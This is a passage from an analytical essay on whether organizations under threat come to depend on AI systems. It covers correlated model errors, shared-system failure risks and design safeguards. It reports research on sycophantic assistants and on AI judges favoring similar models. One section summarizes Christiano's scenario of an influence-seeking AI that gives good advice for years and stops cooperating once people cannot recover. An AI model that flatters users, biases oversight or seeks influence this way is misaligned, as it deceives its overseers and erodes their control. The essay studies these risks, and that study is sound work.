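Threat rigidity implies that a threat will increase an AI system's influence if people already use it daily, but that they will set a new system aside. Asking the AI is a dominant response only for people who have practiced it, so the executives who told Yotzov and colleagues that they never use AI would be unlikely to start depending on it in a crisis. The prediction would be wrong if threatened organizations regularly let unfamiliar systems guide important decisions. Buying a new system would not refute it, because organizations can invest in a technology and still keep their old methods, as the newspapers in Gilbert's study did with the internet. Since people have more to ask about in a crisis, researchers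 should measure whether a familiar system's share of all consultations rises, rather than just the number of questions people ask it.

Leaders who tighten control will probably keep the formal right to decide but may lose real authority to the AI system that frames their options. The 1981 model predicts the tighter control and narrower information, while the claim about lost authority relies on Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. An experiment could ask teams to choose from a list of options prepared by an AI system. Half of the teams would get a list without the best option, and half of the teams with each type of list would be placed under threat. The prediction would gain some support if threatened leaders were less likely to discover the missing option, though those who still talked to staff such as the night pharmacist might find it anyway.

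If people blame the AI system for the crisis, they will probably rely on it less. In the 1981 model, a group that blames a crisis on its own failings becomes less willing to follow its leader, and an AI system that the group trusted as an adviser should lose influence in the same way. But people may also abandon a system because they have seen it fail. Gans expects workers to lose trust after bad results and restrict AI to tasks that seem safe, even when the organization is not under threat.

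Researchers could tell these explanations apart by looking at what happens to the chief executive who chose the system. If the staff blame the network for the system's failure, the 1981 model predicts that the chief executive will lose influence too. If they blame the vendor and expect to recover, they should unite behind the chief executive while abandoning the system.

Blame will reduce reliance only if people have another way to work. If the hospitals threw out their paper forms two years ago, the staff may stop trusting the system and still have to use it.

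## What happens when many decisions depend on one AI system

Suppose the hospitals' AI system has a good record, the staff trust it, and by Tuesday almost every decision at headquarters starts from its advice. Whether decisions get worse depends partly on how often the system is right and partly on whether the people it replaces would have made different mistakes.

### Five advisers or one AI system

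Suppose the chief executive faces a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a ward can safely stay open. Each of five advisers is right 80% of the time, and the AI system is right 90% of the time. If the advisers make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 94.2% of the time. The chief executive therefore does better by following the majority than by following the AI system, even though each adviser is less accurate than the system.

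The advisers lose this advantage if they tend to be wrong on the same cases, which is correlated error. Suppose all five give the same answer in a share c of cases, perhaps because they all believed the head of IT's first account. Five copies of one answer are worth no more than one, so in those cases the majority is right only 80% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

(1 − c) × 0.942 + c × 0.80 = 0.942 − 0.142c.

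The AI system does better once c exceeds about 0.30. A threatened group could easily reach that level because groupthink and deference push people strongly toward one view. The chief executive might then be right to prefer the AI system, but only because the advisers have stopped thinking independently.

An organization can also use both. If the AI system replaces one adviser and the other four stay independent, the majority is right 95.7% of the time, which is better than either arrangement alone. But if those four look up the system's answer and adopt it, accuracy falls to 90%, and the chief executive sees a unanimous vote. Asking the advisers to write down their own answers before they see the system's would avoid this with almost no extra effort.

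### Whether several AI systems would disagree

A network short of staff might instead ask several AI systems and follow the majority. This helps only if the systems make different mistakes.

In the example above, c is also the correlation between any two advisers' errors. N advisers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) independent advisers, so five advisers with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the same mathematics to explain why adding AI agents to a vote eventually stops helping, and recommends examining the agents' reasoning instead of just counting their answers.

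*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when different small models made rough numerical estimates, their errors had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Thirty answers from a single model were typically worth 1.1 to 1.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of AI systems that judge other systems' answers, derives a ceiling on what extra judges can add. At a correlation of 0.591, the formula above gives a ceiling of about 1.7 independent answers, however many models one asks.

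Larger models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

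Models from the same company tended to be more alike, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A hospital that bought advice from two companies to be safe could therefore get nearly the same advice from both, including the same mistakes.

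These percentages apply only when both models are wrong, so they do not show how often models fail together. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, with a measure of agreement that subtracts what the models' accuracy alone would produce. For example, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong in 82% of cases by chance. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them.

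Some of this similarity may come from the tests. If an answer key contains an error, every good model will give the right answer and be marked wrong. But that would not explain why Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge marked 71% of answers correct for a small model from its own family and 67% for a rival, although the rival had scored 51% to the small model's 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Asking a second AI system to check the first is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

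Companies have since released much better models, but newer studies still find shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The study attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors, though giving weak models the same vote as strong ones must also have lowered its accuracy. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but nobody could have known beforehand which one to believe, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

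Institutions can partly adjust for shared errors by changing how many votes a decision needs. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) analyzed 174,384 votes by 28 language models on yes-or-no decisions. Setting the required number of votes according to the harm from each kind of mistake reduced losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority, even assuming errors were independent. The overall reduction was about 16%. If wrongly closing an emergency department is much worse than wrongly keeping it open, the hospitals might require four votes out of five to close one, although no threshold can help when all five systems are wrong.

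People share errors too, and none of these studies compares five AI systems with five hospital managers. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. That suggests replacing people with AI systems would narrow the range of ideas, but the finding may not apply to decisions about ambulances.

### When the system agrees with the chief executive

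An AI system can also share its user's errors. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that five leading AI assistants consistently tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. They traced this partly to training on human ratings, because people tend to prefer answers that match their views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it made the system too flattering. Developers have since worked on the problem, so these examples don't show how common it is now.

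Suppose the chief executive thinks there is a 60% chance that the attackers only locked the records, and asks the system whether that is what happened. The system agrees 95% of the time when the chief executive is right, but also 70% of the time when the chief executive is wrong. Its agreement should therefore raise the chief executive's confidence only to 67%. If the chief executive wrongly believes that the system agrees with only 10% of mistaken views, confidence will rise to 93%.

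Agreement of this kind would reinforce a leader's first belief, and the restriction of information would make it harder to correct. Asking "what might explain these reports?" before mentioning any theory should reduce the risk. (Park found that trained models were slow to change their recommendations, but a system could respond slowly to new circumstances and still be quick to endorse its user's opinion.)

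### Ten agencies with one system

Suppose ten agencies, including the hospital network, the ambulance service and the water company, each have a 5% chance that their AI system will fail badly in a crisis. The average number of agencies hit by a failure is 0.5 per crisis, whether they use separate systems or share one. But sharing a system makes the agencies more likely to fail at the same time.

| | Ten independent systems | One shared system |
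|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that no agency fails | 60% | 95% |
| Chance that all ten fail | About 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 20 |

Sharing one AI system is better if the goal is to get through a crisis with no failures at all. It is worse if the agencies depend on one another for help, because a hospital whose system fails can send patients to a neighbor only if the neighbor's system still works. Suppose ten agencies each face a 5% chance of system failure, and the harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so that ten failures are a hundred times as bad as one. If a single failure counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.725 with independent systems and 5 with a shared one. Even a shared system with only a 1% chance of failure would have an expected harm of 1, which is more than that of the independent systems.

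The figure of 1 in 10 trillion is unrealistically low, since one storm or one attacker can disable ten separate systems. Buying different AI systems would not reduce the risk that far either. If the ten systems all have the same outcome in 30% of cases and fail independently in the rest, the chance that all ten fail is about 1 in 67.

Kim and colleagues simulated a milder version of this problem in hiring. Twenty firms ranked the same applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a language model chosen at random from a set, about 20% received none. Random ranking is an extreme comparison, because the firms all had the same job description and even twenty careful human recruiters would reject some of the same people. But the simulation shows how someone can lose every chance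 at once if one system underrates them. Similarly, if the hospitals' system wrongly ranks a patient last for transfer, every hospital in the region could turn the patient away.

Using a variety of systems also has drawbacks. *Software-Vendor Diversification* (Gong, Liang and Ramasubbu, 2023) studied 918 large US firms during the dot-com collapse and the global financial crisis, and found that buying software from many vendors could make a firm more rigid and hurt its performance in these shocks. A plausible reason is that a firm can't easily change one program when a dozen others depend on it. The study concerns ordinary software and the performance of single firms, so it does not show that ten agencies should share one AI system. It does suggest having different agencies use different systems, while keeping each agency's own systems simple.

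### Christiano's scenario

Much of the wider concern about failures like these comes from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, describes a society that has automated much of its economy, government and military. He expects an unrecoverable catastrophe to come during a period of vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, the shock causes a few automated systems to fail. Those failures create conditions that other systems were not trained for, so more of them fail, and frightened people then make mistakes too.

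An ordinary error shared by several AI systems could start a cascade of failures, even if none of the systems had aims of its own. If nobody recorded a bridge closure, for example, the hospitals' system might send ambulances to the bridge while the police's system sent patrol cars there. Agencies could reduce this risk by testing their systems in unusual conditions and keeping a way to work without them.

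Christiano's main fear is instead that training could produce a system that seeks influence. Training keeps whatever behavior scores well, and such a system would score well because being helpful is a good way to gain influence. It would give sensible advice for years so that people consulted it more widely. Once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation, it would have less reason to cooperate. People can repair or replace machines after an ordinary accident, but they probably could not remove these capable systems.

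A good record is therefore reassuring about ordinary error but much less so about influence-seeking, since a system that seeks influence could also have a good record. The studies of correlated error support only the concern about shared mistakes, because a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model seeks influence. Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he thought it very plausible that training would produce them by default.

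Christiano argues that people will come to depend on AI because it is useful, and that countries that hold back will fall behind. His argument does not involve threat rigidity. But if threat does make people rely more on a familiar system, they would rely on it most just as conditions move away from those it was trained for. Christiano also imagines military leaders who give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. These leaders would have lost their real authority while keeping their formal authority, and they might discover this only in an emergency.

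### How AI could widen the search

The same AI system could counteract threat rigidity if people used it differently. Because it can read every message that reaches headquarters, it could point out that five wards' separate reports of "minor charting issues" all involve doses, a pattern no single ward manager would notice. If nobody from the finance office is in the room, it could also work out what sending patients elsewhere would cost.

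Taking even a little work off headquarters might help a great deal. In the model by Hubbard and colleagues, headquarters coped with 60 new requests a day but broke down at 65. An AI system that correctly answered five routine requests a day would have prevented the breakdown.

An AI system could also argue against the group. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), by Chiang, Lu and colleagues, reports an experiment in which groups made decisions with the help of an AI recommendation. A language model then challenged either the recommendation or the majority's opinion. The results suggested that challenging the recommendation could help groups judge when to rely on AI, usually without making the task feel much more demanding.

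This is promising for an office where nobody wants to contradict the chief executive, because an AI system has no career to protect. But the experiment did not test groups under threat, and de Wit's more threatened students tended to keep their wrong answers even after receiving good clues. A system instructed to object will also object to good plans, so busy executives may learn to skip its objections. And if the same model writes both the plan and the criticism, the criticism may miss whatever the plan missed, including what the night pharmacist knows.

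### Designing the system before the crisis

Researchers were designing computer systems to counter rigidity long before modern AI. In *Reexamining threat rigidity*, Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009) argued that organizations could reduce rigidity by borrowing from high-reliability organizations and from crew resource management, which trains flight crews to share information and question one another.

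*Dynamic Emergency Response Management for Large Scale Decision Making in Extreme Events* (Turoff, White, Plotnick et al., 2008) proposes that authority move to the people closest to a problem, by location or by knowledge, while senior managers oversee the work and find resources. It also proposes command centers without a single physical site, because Hurricane Katrina and the attacks of September 11, 2001 had put centralized ones out of action. A single AI system running on one company's computers has a similar weakness.

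In their method for reaching decisions, experts vote anonymously on pairs of options, and the system shows where they disagree so that they can skip what they agree on. Anyone can change a vote later or announce an intention to vote. Suppose 20 experts are considering which emergency department to close. Eight prefer the northern one, four prefer the southern one, and eight are waiting for more information. The display would show that the northern option has 67% of the votes so far, but that its share could fall to 40% if everyone still waiting chose the southern one. A chief executive told only that "the experts favor closing the northern department" would not know that the result could change.

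*Supporting Pre-Existing Teams in Crisis With IT* (McKinney, 2008) lists eight design principles by Turoff and others. One is that every piece of information should carry its source, time and status, which would also help with AI in particular. If the hospitals followed this principle, the chief executive could see that three deputies' reports all came from one AI summary, and that the summary relied on a ward report from Sunday night.

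McKinney also distinguishes emergencies defined in advance, such as an engine failure, from new kinds of crisis. An electronic checklist works well for an engine failure, but in a new crisis a team needs to talk to other experts to find out what is happening. In 2008 automated support largely meant checklists and displays, but today's AI systems can reason about situations that nobody planned for. Teams still need to talk to other people when those people know relevant facts that haven't been recorded.

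These designs rest more on experience and argument than on experiments. McKinney acknowledges that crises are too rare and dangerous to provide many observations. For *Designing Disaster Information Management Systems 2.0*, Meesters, Nespeca and Comes (2019) examined the principles through interviews, focus groups and workshops with 70 people in Jakarta, a city that often floods. Residents relied on WhatsApp and Facebook during floods because they already used them every day. This fits an older premise, quoted by Meesters and colleagues, that a system people do not use regularly before an emergency will never be of use during one.

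Daily use also makes consulting an AI system a habit, so the hospitals' staff will probably use it under threat the way they normally do, whether that is to find out which colleague knows about medication records or to get an answer without asking anyone.

### Whether reliance would recede

Some effects of a shock fade quickly. The hedge fund's messages returned to their usual pattern within a day or two. But Boris Johnson kept convening his small group of ministers after the illness that had prompted the arrangement, and the electronics company's employees still rated their work as less creative five months after the layoffs ended. None of these cases involved AI, and direct evidence is lacking on whether institutions rely less on AI after a crisis.

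Systems that governments build for an emergency can outlast it. In 1971 US officials took a week to adapt a computer conferencing system for a freeze on wages and prices, then used it over the next decade for strikes, fuel shortages and natural disasters. The system connected a few hundred people and did not recommend decisions, so its survival was probably a good thing.

The 1981 model gives some reason to expect reliance on AI to recede after the crisis, because if threat narrowed the chief executive's sources, they should widen again once the threat has passed. But weeks of constant use would have strengthened the habit of asking the system. If the crisis ended well, people may credit the system even if the outage would have ended anyway. Managers might cut the jobs of people whose work the system took over, and the remaining staff would get less practice working without it. Christiano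 expects that a large effort to reduce dependence on AI could be very expensive, and the expense is easiest to put off when nothing is going wrong.

The hospitals could find out which effect is stronger by comparing the share of decisions that started from the system's advice before the attack, during it and six months later. They could also run one ward without the system for a day each month. If the ward struggles more each time, the staff are losing the ability to work without the system, even if they consult it no more often than before.
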